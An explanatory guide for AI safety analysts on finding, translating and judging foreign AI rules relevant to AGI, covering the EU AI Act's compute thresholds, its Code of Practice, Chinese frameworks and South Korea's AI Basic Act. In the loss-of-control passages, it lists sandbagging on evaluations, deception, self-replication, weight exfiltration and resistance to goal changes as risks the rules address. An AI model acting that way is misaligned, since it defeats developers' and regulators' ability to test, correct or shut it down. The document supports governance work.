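# Tracking AGI-Relevant Regulation Outside the United States: Sources, Translation and Reliability

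## Why foreign AI rules are hard to follow in English

Governments outside the United States have begun to write rules for the most capable AI systems. China has binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The European Union and South Korea have passed general AI laws. Japan has a lighter law meant mainly to promote the technology, and the United Kingdom relies mostly on existing regulators and a state testing institute. Tracking these rules means finding the documents, working out what they require and of whom, and noticing when they change. People who work on AI safety need this information, but many of them can't read Chinese, Korean or Japanese.

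Language is only part of the difficulty. British documents are written in English, and the EU publishes its laws in all its official languages, with each version having equal legal standing. South Korean and Japanese laws are often translated into English, but the translations have no legal force. Chinese documents are the hardest to follow because many are never translated, and outsiders often cannot tell from the title whether a document is legally binding.

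### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or surpasses people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Legislators seldom use the term. They write instead about general-purpose AI or about frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is a rough guide to what the model can do, but it is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

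A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that its behaviour depends on. If a developer releases them openly, anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot undo the release.

Loss of control means an AI system acting outside effective human oversight. The Chinese term, 失控 (shīkòng), also covers ordinary malfunction, and official documents use it in both senses. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a 2024 Chinese framework did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In guidelines on AI agents from May 2026, Chinese regulators listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, where the term seems much closer to malfunction.

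### Who makes the rules

Four kinds of body produce the documents. A legislature passes statutes. A ministry or regulator writes detailed rules and usually enforces them. A standards committee sets out technical methods, such as ways to test a model before release. A state AI safety institute studies and tests models and advises the government, but generally cannot give companies orders.

| Kind of body | China | European Union | United Kingdom | South Korea | Japan |
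|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | National People's Congress | European Parliament and Council | Parliament | National Assembly | National Diet |
| Ministry or regulator | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | European Commission | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministry of Science and ICT | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |
| Standards committee | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 | British Standards Institution | Korean Agency for Technology and Standards | Japanese Industrial Standards Committee |
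| AI safety institute | China AI Safety & Development Association | AI Office, inside the Commission | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |

The institutions don't fit the table's categories neatly. The EU's AI Office is both a regulator and the nearest thing the EU has to a safety institute. The Chinese association is a group of leading institutions, which launched it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The CAC does some of its work through TC260. According to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the specialist newsletter Geopolitechs, the regulator has held back from new binding rules since its generative AI regulation and maintains its influence through the committee's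 annual framework. An analyst who watched only the legislature and the regulator would miss this influence.

### From the issuing body to the reader

Typically, the issuing body publishes a rule, someone translates it, specialists comment on it, an editor files it in a database, and a journalist reports it. Many readers see only the news report. The framework just mentioned, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, is a good example to follow through these stages.

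TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) with its own English text, which a European standards expert posted to China passed on with a note of its source. Even with such a direct source, a reader can still end up with the wrong version. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, and zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, a community index of official documents, dates version 3.0 to 14 September 2026, so the 2024 English text is now two versions behind. Readers can also confuse the issuer. For version 2.0, Digital Policy Alert's entry *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* credits the committee, while The Straits Times credits the CAC. Both attributions are understandable because the two bodies work closely together, but a reader who mistakes the framework for a regulator's order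 will give it too much weight.

Translation takes time, and not every document gets translated. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published its English version of China's guidelines for AI standards on 1 October 2025, fifteen months after the Chinese text came out. Translators also have to choose between meanings that the original leaves open. Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. A translator's habitual choice between the two can therefore determine whether an English reader thinks a rule concerns dangerous models or hackers.

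Commentators can quote a speech accurately and still mislead readers by quoting too little of it. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness", and some observers concluded that China would keep releasing open weights whatever the risk. Webster, who edits a Stanford translation project, went back to the speech and found that the line came from the first of four "views" on AI development. The second called for security and controllability, and Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and security, which fits the whole speech much better than the observers' interpretation does.

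Expert commentary on an official site can also be mistaken for the regulator's own words. The Straits Times reported that the CAC's website carried an expert interpretation of version 2.0 that linked the new principle of "preventing loss of control" to threats to human survival. The newspaper labelled it as an interpretation, but a summary might leave out that label.

Database editors have to put each document in a category, and the categories may not fit. Digital Policy Alert files version 2.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* under "Cybersecurity regulation". The framework is not binding (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*), so anyone who counts regulations by filtering the database will wrongly include it. Editors may also trim the text. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, warns that its copy of version 1.0 is unofficial, that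 footnotes and tables may be missing, and that a second editor has yet to check its subject tags. Readers have to scroll down to see this warning, and it could easily be lost when the data is exported to a spreadsheet.

The detail most often lost in news reports is who made a statement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips from China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) attributes each Chinese response to its source. A foreign ministry spokesperson complained of "fearmongering", while the phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Stan (2026) covered the same events under the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, which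 attributes the Cold War line to "Beijing". Editorials in a state newspaper carry some weight, but they are not foreign ministry statements.

The gap between headline and article was wider in Free Press Journal's December story *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The people in it, who spoke on a panel in Hong Kong, are a laboratory director who sits on a national advisory committee, a university dean, and the head of a research institute. None of those who reject a slowdown is a leader of China as most readers would understand the word.

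### Who translates and interprets

University projects do the most careful translation. Stanford's DigiChina has published translations and context since 2017. It also publishes lexicon entries on single terms and forums in which several specialists interpret the same event, so a newcomer can see where experts disagree. CSET's translators explain their choices in notes. When CSET translates 网络强国 as "cyber powerhouse", a note lists "cyber superpower" and "network powerhouse" among the alternatives, so readers are less likely to draw conclusions from the English wording alone.

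Specialist newsletters are quicker and closer to the debate. *ChinAI #343* is part of a roughly weekly series in which Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese-language writing about AI. Much of this writing is discussion around the rules, and it is good for learning what Chinese researchers and companies argue about. The closest fit for safety researchers is probably *AI Safety in China*, published by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Concordia put out four briefs between 10 September and 29 October 2026, including one on version 3.0 of the framework nine days after its release. But these newsletters have small teams, and in early 2025 a single issue of *AI Safety in China* had to cover January to March because the staff were busy with the Paris summit and other research.

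Think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where Sheehan and Singer work, are slower but better at explaining why a document exists and how it fits with earlier ones. Law firms write for clients who must comply, so their notes tend to be prompt and precise about who owes which duty and from what date. They have less reason to cover documents that create no duties, which contain some of the most striking Chinese language on loss of control. Commercial news services sell fast coverage. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) covered version 2.0, but non-subscribers see only a summary that breaks off after the word "Drafted".

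For documents that none of these have translated, the zh-ai-community index has plain-English summaries. It lists 40 documents from 2017 to 2026. A summary is enough to decide whether a text is worth translating in full, but a legal claim shouldn't rest on it.

### From finished texts to how they are made

A decade or so ago, there was little to read in English about Chinese technology policy, which went largely unexamined in mainstream international discussion, according to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, an essay adapted from a 2023 working paper. By 2023, analysts were often publishing translations within days of a document's release, but many foreign commentators still ignored the contents. Some dismissed the regulations as rules that the Communist Party could disregard at will. Others cited them merely to support their own arguments, as when the American senator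 Chuck Schumer called China's efforts a "wake up call" in arguing for regulation at home.

Specialists had meanwhile moved "further up the policy supply chain", as Sheehan puts it, to study the scholars, companies, journalists and officials who shape a rule before it is published. Sheehan starts from an adopted regulation, breaks it into its terms and requirements, and traces each one back to its origins. The term "algorithmic recommendation" leads back to a party backlash in 2017 against news apps from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Officials worried that feeds chosen by software would weaken the party's hold on the news. Later, public anger over delivery riders' working conditions led the drafters to add clauses on those too. "Deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated media, came into use through the technology company Tencent, which wanted a less alarming term than "deepfakes".

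This kind of history helps with prediction. The recommendation rules created a registry in which companies must file details of their algorithms, and regulators used it again for deep synthesis and generative AI. An analyst who already understood the registry would have been less surprised when it was reused. But the method is biased towards ideas that succeeded, because it starts from rules that were adopted, so it is less useful for predicting which of today's proposals will fail. According to Geopolitechs, many academic debates in China now seem to have little effect on policy. If that is right, a lively debate among Chinese professors is weak evidence that a rule is coming.

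### What safety researchers decide on this basis

Anyone planning defences against AI misuse has to guess whether strong Chinese models will stay free to download. In October 2026, China opened a consultation on its list of technologies whose export it bars or restricts. The title of Concordia AI's brief says the new controls were "not the end of open weight", but someone who had seen only the words "AI export controls" might well have planned for Chinese models to stop being free to download.

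Cooperation between governments also depends on such details. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) explains that China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to set up an official dialogue on AI. After a summit in September, they announced a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents, though its present status is unclear. Gong Ke, one of the Hong Kong panellists, said that the two sides should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents must be reported. To help with that, a researcher has to know what 失控 covers in each Chinese document.

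The largest of these decisions is whether to slow down. If American developers paused or slowed their work, would China join, or at least not race ahead? The headline about the Hong Kong panel suggests a flat refusal, but the Free Press Journal article reports that Gao Wen, the laboratory director, wanted any restrictions aimed at systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and that Gong favoured mandatory incident reporting. Neither position amounts to joining a slowdown, but both leave room for negotiation.

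Some analysts think China's response matters less than people suppose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow them closely. On that account, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, so the United States could regulate without a deal. The conclusion depends on the estimate of how much China gains by following, which is hard to measure from outside.

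Misreadings of China can still affect the choice. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that many claims about a Chinese advantage mistake ambitions for achievements. Official plans are easy to misread this way. The manufacturing policy in which CSET's translators encountered "cyber powerhouse" lists what China's core AI technologies "shall achieve" by 2027, and a hurried reader can mistake these targets for forecasts or even results. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States would be more comfortable with pacing if it were further ahead. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

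## What makes a rule relevant to AGI

A rule, draft or standard is relevant to AGI if it would change how developers build, test or release the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or how people keep those systems under control, whether or not the text mentions AGI. To apply this definition, an analyst has to work out whether a document would cover a frontier model and, if so, what the developer would have to do differently.

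China's 2023 regulation on generative AI meets the definition. It also covers weak chatbots, but a company generally has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it can offer a frontier model to the Chinese public. The EU's labelling duties do not meet the definition. According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), companies must now use labels or watermarks to show that a chatbot or an image is AI-generated. The strongest models have to comply too, but labelling doesn't change what a model can do, how its developer tests it or when it comes out.

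Drafts and voluntary standards count because developers respond to them. For instance, the export controls that China proposed in October would require licences for the core technology of very large models. ChinaTalk (2026) pointed out that the proposal gave companies a reason to rush major releases before the rule became final.

### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act contains the fullest set of AGI-relevant rules outside the United States. It starts with a broad class, general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, has duties that have little to do with AGI, which are to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a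 summary of the training data.

Within this class, the Act singles out models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. All the computation used in training counts towards this threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the provision current to July 2026.

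The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The provider can argue in the notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so filing a weak objection does not delay them.

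The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (weights), benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

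Counting operations is a crude test, and designation should compensate for that. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given low priority to the rules on designation criteria, so for now the compute figure probably determines the outcome in most cases.

A provider whose model has systemic-risk status has four further duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but they lose those exemptions for models in this class.

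Most people who modify someone else's model avoid a provider's duties, because they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Training away an open model's safeguards takes far less than that, so the duties stay with the original developer. Shrinking a model is a less effective way to avoid them. A smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it did, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

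### The Code of Practice and loss of control

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to prove by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, but they have the same legal duties if they offer such models in the EU.

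The safety chapter is officially available only in English. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it with a statement by the chairs who led the drafting. A signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers. The tiers must be defined by measurable capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Before release, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides, with a safety margin, whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps.

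Signatories promise to continue developing a model, or to release it, only if its risks are acceptable. A company that finds an unacceptable risk halfway through training has therefore committed to fixing the problem before continuing. By the time a model reaches the market, the company must give the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision to proceed. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

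As CSET explains, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It gives possible causes such as deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that create or improve other AI systems.

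Other provisions build on that definition. Deception includes cases where a model detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms, so a company can't simply trust reassuring test results. The list of insider threats to security includes AI models themselves. If a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, the company must report it within five days of learning that the model was involved. The report to the AI Office must also describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. These provisions are among the most specific on AGI-related dangers in any government-endorsed text, though neither the commitments nor the glossary uses the word AGI.

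The chapter is weaker on how much risk is too much. Each company sets its own risk tiers and decides what is acceptable, so two companies could accept very different levels of loss-of-control risk. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that policymakers lack a shared understanding of "loss of control" that they could act on, even though the term appears in the Code, in American legislation and in company policies. An analyst can use the Code's definition to see that the chapter is relevant, but a regulator can't use it to measure the risk.

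### Would a search for "AGI" be enough?

Someone short of time might search official texts for "AGI" and its equivalents in other languages, and read only what comes up. The argument for doing this would run roughly as follows:

1. A rule that matters for AGI is a rule about AGI.
2. A rule about AGI uses the term.
3. A search finds the documents that use the term.
4. Few other documents use it.
5. So a search for the term finds nearly all the relevant rules and little else.

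A rule can be relevant to AGI without mentioning it, because lawmakers usually regulate things they can observe, such as computing power, the release of a product or an accident. A duty triggered by training compute would bind a company building AGI even if the legislators had never heard of AGI. Officials who do have AGI-related dangers in mind may describe them in other words, as the Code does.

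The search also requires the full text, but many trackers offer only summaries. In Chinese, the usual phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so the result may depend on the translator.

The term "AGI" is also not a reliable sign that a rule is relevant. In 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures whose title can be translated as promoting "artificial general intelligence", but they deal mostly with computing power, data and opportunities to try out the technology. A search for the term would return these measures and miss the EU's systemic-risk rules. It would correctly return a law that required a licence to train AGI, but the EU, China, South Korea, Japan and the UK have no such law.

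The search could include more terms, such as "frontier", "systemic risk" and 失控. That would find more relevant documents but also many more irrelevant ones, and somebody would have to read them to see what they require. A plain search for "AGI" is still worth setting up as an automatic alert, because legislators have mostly avoided the word and a binding text that used it would be significant.

### Thresholds, risks, agents and weights

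Four other features are more useful for finding candidates, though each gives some wrong results.

An analyst who relies on numerical thresholds to identify relevant rules will find the EU's 10^25 rule, which is clearly relevant, but also the 10^23 line for general-purpose models. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the 10^23 line, and possibly 126 more. Most were far from the frontier, and the ordinary duties for general-purpose models are largely paperwork. The analyst would also miss China's generative AI regulation, which has no threshold.

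Searching for named risks is a good way to find the Code's safety chapter. In Chinese standards, however, a search for 失控 ("loss of control") also returns standards on car batteries, because the Chinese for thermal runaway (a battery overheating uncontrollably) is 热失控. Those results are easy to rule out, but China's guidelines on AI agents are harder to judge because they use the term ambiguously. Searching for risks would also probably miss China's proposed export licences for large models, which ChinaTalk considers mainly a way to protect intellectual property.

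Rules on autonomous agents deserve attention because few good ones exist. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that existing policies often don't directly address who authorises an agent, who monitors it and who can intervene. Singapore's voluntary framework of January 2026 tries to address these questions by asking organisations to limit what agents can access and to decide when a human must approve an action. The word "autonomous" doesn't by itself make a rule relevant, since it also describes the cars in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, and software that only drives isn't general-purpose AI. The EU's systemic-risk duties are easy to overlook in a search for rules on agents because they apply to the model, before anyone has turned it into an agent.

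Some rules control who may obtain a model's weights. China's export proposal covers the weights, source code and architecture of very large models. The Code has a related requirement that companies protect weights against attackers including a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. China's export list has also restricted recommendation technology since 2020, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm, a valuable model but not a general-purpose one. An analyst who looked only for controls on weights would miss South Korea's duty to assess and reduce risks, which doesn't depend on who holds the weights.

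### One model and three thresholds

The EU, South Korea and China all use training compute, but they combine it with other criteria in different ways. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute figure to a government decree, and China's thresholds are still only proposed.

| | EU | South Korea | China (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least 10^26 FLOP |
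| Parameters | No threshold | No threshold | At least 2 trillion |
| Other criteria | Designation by the Commission | State-of-the-art technology and serious potential harm | In the global top ten on performance, usage, safety or another measure |
| How they combine | Either route is enough | All are necessary | Any one is enough |
| Consequence | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, reports to the ministry | Licence to export weights and other core technology |

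A model with 2.4 trillion parameters that took 2×10^25 operations to train would be at twice the EU's compute threshold. The Commission would presume systemic risk, and the provider would have to notify it and could try to rebut the presumption. In South Korea the same model would fall outside the rule however capable it is, because the rule requires every criterion to be met and the model has only a fifth of the necessary compute. The model also falls short of the compute figure in China's proposal, but it meets the criterion of more than two trillion parameters, and one criterion is enough. Its developer would need a licence to export the core technology.

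Such models exist or nearly do. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs behind released Chinese models took about 2×10^25 operations, and that four Chinese models have more than two trillion parameters. One of the four is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The "A95B" indicates that only about 95 billion parameters are active at a time, a design called a mixture of experts.

With this design, a model can have many parameters but need relatively little compute to train. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. With 95 billion active parameters, 2×10^25 operations are enough to train on about 35 trillion tokens. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, training on the same data would take about 5×10^26 operations, five times the South Korean and Chinese compute figures.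 ChinaTalk therefore considers parameter count a much better guide to the Chinese frontier, but adds that developers choose the count and could keep it just under two trillion.

The European and South Korean thresholds determine who has to manage risks, while the Chinese one determines what needs permission to be exported. So the thresholds don't show that the EU and China consider this model dangerous and South Korea doesn't. A database that recorded only "above threshold: yes" for the EU and China would hide the difference between their rules.

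### The case for a narrower definition

A definition based on effects requires a lot of reading. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI, which required 528 judgements for a single snapshot. Someone who also follows drafts and standards in several foreign languages could easily spend most of the week on documents that turn out to be irrelevant, while an important one remains untranslated.

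There is a good case for tracking only binding rules with a threshold near the frontier. Two analysts would usually agree on which rules qualify, and the list would be short enough to check often. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter also wanted a narrow scope. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and urged the Commission to keep the rules aimed at the most advanced models.

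A threshold that covers few models at first may later cover many. The chairs warned that the 10^25 threshold, which applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, could cover hundreds within a few years. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision.

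The Commission's research arm then published six reports on regulating general-purpose models. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), they covered compute thresholds and whether a model's reach should count. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but the July 2026 text of the Act still sets it at 10^25. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI without a fixed threshold, so their definition won't go out of date in the same way, but someone has to decide which models it covers.

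Limiting the list to binding rules would be worse, because it would exclude the Code, which contains the EU's most detailed treatment of loss of control, as well as the Chinese export proposal and every voluntary standard. These are the texts that analysts can use to anticipate the next binding rule.

It is better to keep the broader definition and apply it strictly. A document should go on the list only if the analyst can name something that a frontier model's developer would do differently because of it. The Code clearly qualifies, because the developer would test for loss of control and report to the AI Office. For Beijing's 2023 measures, it is hard to name anything beyond applying for support. China's guidelines on agents are a less clear case, and deciding it requires reading the guidelines themselves, not just a newspaper's list of the risks they mention.

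## Finding and preserving the official text

An analyst needs a rule's official text to work out what the rule would make a developer do differently, but a search usually turns up other material first. The official text is the version that the responsible body issued, in the language that has legal effect.

The most common substitute for the official text is a press release. The ministry that wrote the rule often publishes one the same day, but officials choose what to include, and it isn't legally binding. Question-and-answer notes are more detailed. The CAC usually posts an official's answers to reporters alongside a new regulation, and the European Commission keeps long lists of frequently asked questions about the AI Act. These notes are good evidence of how a regulator interprets its own rule, but if an answer conflicts with the rule, a court will follow the rule.

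Government-backed translations are easy to mistake for the official text. The Korea Legislation Research Institute, a state-funded body, translates Korean statutes into English, but the list on its *Recently Translated* page ends with a warning that the translations are "neither official nor legally effective".

Leaked drafts are the earliest texts available, but they also go out of date fastest. In January 2024 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published a near-final text of the EU's AI Act before the member states had voted on it, so lawyers could start work months early. But the article on models with systemic risk was numbered 52a in that text and became Article 51 in the Act the EU published in July.

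### Where governments publish

| | Adopted texts | Drafts | Language with legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Legislature's law database; websites of the State Council, CAC and industry ministry | Website of the body drafting the rule | Chinese |
| EU | Official Journal, on the EUR-Lex website | Commission's "Have Your Say" portal; Council's document register | All 24 official languages equally |
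| UK | National Archives' legislation website | Parliament's bill pages; government consultation pages | English (also Welsh, for laws of the Welsh Parliament) |
| Japan | Official Gazette; e-Gov law database | Diet's bill pages; e-Gov public comment pages | Japanese |
| South Korea | Official Gazette; Korean Law Information Center | National Assembly's bill database; ministries' notice boards | Korean |

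Where to find a Chinese legal document depends on who issued it. The legislature's database covers statutes and State Council regulations. Departmental rules, including the 2023 rules on generative AI, are in a separate State Council collection, so someone who searched only the legislature's database would conclude that China had no such rules. The standard text of a statute is the one in the gazette of the legislature's Standing Committee.

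Alongside the Official Journal, EUR-Lex offers consolidated versions of laws, which fold later amendments into the original text. They are much easier to read and are the better choice for most people, but they have no legal effect. Neither does the Commission's article-by-article edition of the AI Act. When the language versions of a law differ, the EU's judges compare them and look at the purpose of the provision. The English version doesn't automatically prevail.

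The Council's register lists some documents that the public can't open. An analyst can still learn from an entry that a negotiating text exists, and anyone can request access to it.

A British Act can be on the statute book for years before all of it applies, because ministers often bring its provisions into force in stages. Japan's Ministry of Justice runs a large database of English translations. South Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation runs the country's main database, the Korean Law Information Center, which holds statutes, administrative rules and court precedents. Programs can fetch the texts through an interface, so an analyst can check for changes automatically.

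Analysts can sometimes find an English summary of a draft regulation through the World Trade Organization. Its members must notify one another of draft technical regulations that may significantly affect trade and that depart from international standards. Each notification includes a short summary in English, French or Spanish and a deadline for comments, usually about 60 days away. Anyone can sign up for email alerts. The attached draft is often only in the original language, so an analyst may learn little more than that it exists and roughly what it covers. The duty to notify applies to rules on goods, and a government that regards its AI rule as regulating a service may never notify it under this agreement. The absence of a notification is therefore weak evidence that no draft exists.

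### One document, several dates

China's policy on AI in manufacturing, the one with the "cyber powerhouse" translation, has at least three dates. According to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), the Chinese authorities formulated the text on 25 December 2025, and it appeared on the industry ministry's website on 7 January 2026. CSET dates its translation 2 March.

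The policy existed for thirteen days before it appeared on the ministry's website. A database that uses the earlier date will list it under 2025, and one that uses the later date will list it under 2026. Someone who merges the two databases could easily count the policy twice, and someone who searches for Chinese AI policies dated January 2026 could miss it.

Binding rules have even more dates. The CAC approved its generative AI regulation on 23 May 2023, issued it on 10 July, posted it on 13 July and brought it into force on 15 August. In the EU, companies' duties can start after a law enters into force. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models applied only from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

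A spreadsheet with a single "date" column will mix different kinds of dates. It is better to have separate columns for adoption, publication, entry into force and application, and another for the day the analyst saved a copy.

### Keeping a copy

A government can change, move or delete a web page, so a link alone doesn't preserve the text. For the manufacturing policy, CSET links to the Chinese source on the ministry's website and to a copy it saved at Perma, an archiving service run by Harvard Law School's library. Readers can compare the two to see what has changed since CSET saved the copy.

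CSET's opening page is a good model for record-keeping. It gives the title in both languages, all eight issuing bodies with their Chinese names, the dates, the two links, and the names of the translator and editor. Another researcher can use the Chinese title to find the document even if both links fail.

An archiving service sometimes stores an error message instead of the document, so somebody has to open the saved copy and check it. A copy of the main page may also leave out appendices, which ministries often post as separate files. CSET considers the manufacturing policy's two appendices unusually detailed on how China plans to deploy large models.

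A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, is also worth recording when the analyst saves the file. Altering the file would change its hash, so a matching hash later shows that the copy hasn't changed. It can't show that the copy matched the ministry's page in the first place, so a copy held by an independent archive is still needed.

The best-documented losses of access to Chinese material are from databases. In spring 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut off foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, among other things. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that studies by American think tanks, including CSET, had helped prompt a wider tightening of access because they used open Chinese sources to write about sensitive subjects. Chinese courts have also posted far fewer judgments to their public database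 since 2021.

Binding AI regulations are probably the documents least likely to disappear, since the CAC wants companies to read them. Papers, procurement notices and expert commentary are at greater risk. Losing them would hurt work like Sheehan's, which traces a regulation back to the debates that produced it.

Some Chinese government sites load in China but not abroad, and a foreign reader can mistake this for a deletion. Before recording a document as withdrawn, it makes sense to try the page from another country and check the other issuers' sites. If a document has eight issuers, there is a fair chance that another has posted the same text.

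### South Korea's AI Basic Act, from bill to law

South Korea publishes its laws openly, so a reader of Korean can follow the AI Basic Act from beginning to end. The important provision for AGI is Article 32, which sets safety duties for the largest models.

The Act began as nineteen bills. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a Korean-language notice of the Act's passage by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, lists five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both. A 2024 English article about "South Korea's AI bill" could be describing any of them. According to *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Yulchon, another Korean law firm, the science committee approved a combined bill on 26 November 2024, the judiciary committee approved it on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December.

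English accounts came out within days, but they weren't always right. On 30 December, Shin & Kim published a notice in Korean and another in English, *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024). According to the English notice, the bill had already gone to the government, but according to the Korean one it was still waiting to be sent. The President had fifteen days from the transfer to veto it, so a reader of the English notice would have started counting too early.

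The English version of the ministry's announcement is worse. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), whose title means roughly "a new prelude to the age of AI", appears on a government smart-city portal in what looks like machine translation. It gives the date of the vote as "1226(neck)". Korean abbreviates Thursday to 목, which also means "neck". The page also says the law starts on "January 1" without giving a year. Readers therefore can't assume that an official has checked the English on a government website.

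The South Korean government promulgated the law on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, to take effect a year later. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) is a full translation of that text, with an archived copy of the Korean. Its introduction dates the law's passage to January 2025, the month of promulgation, but the Assembly had voted in December 2024.

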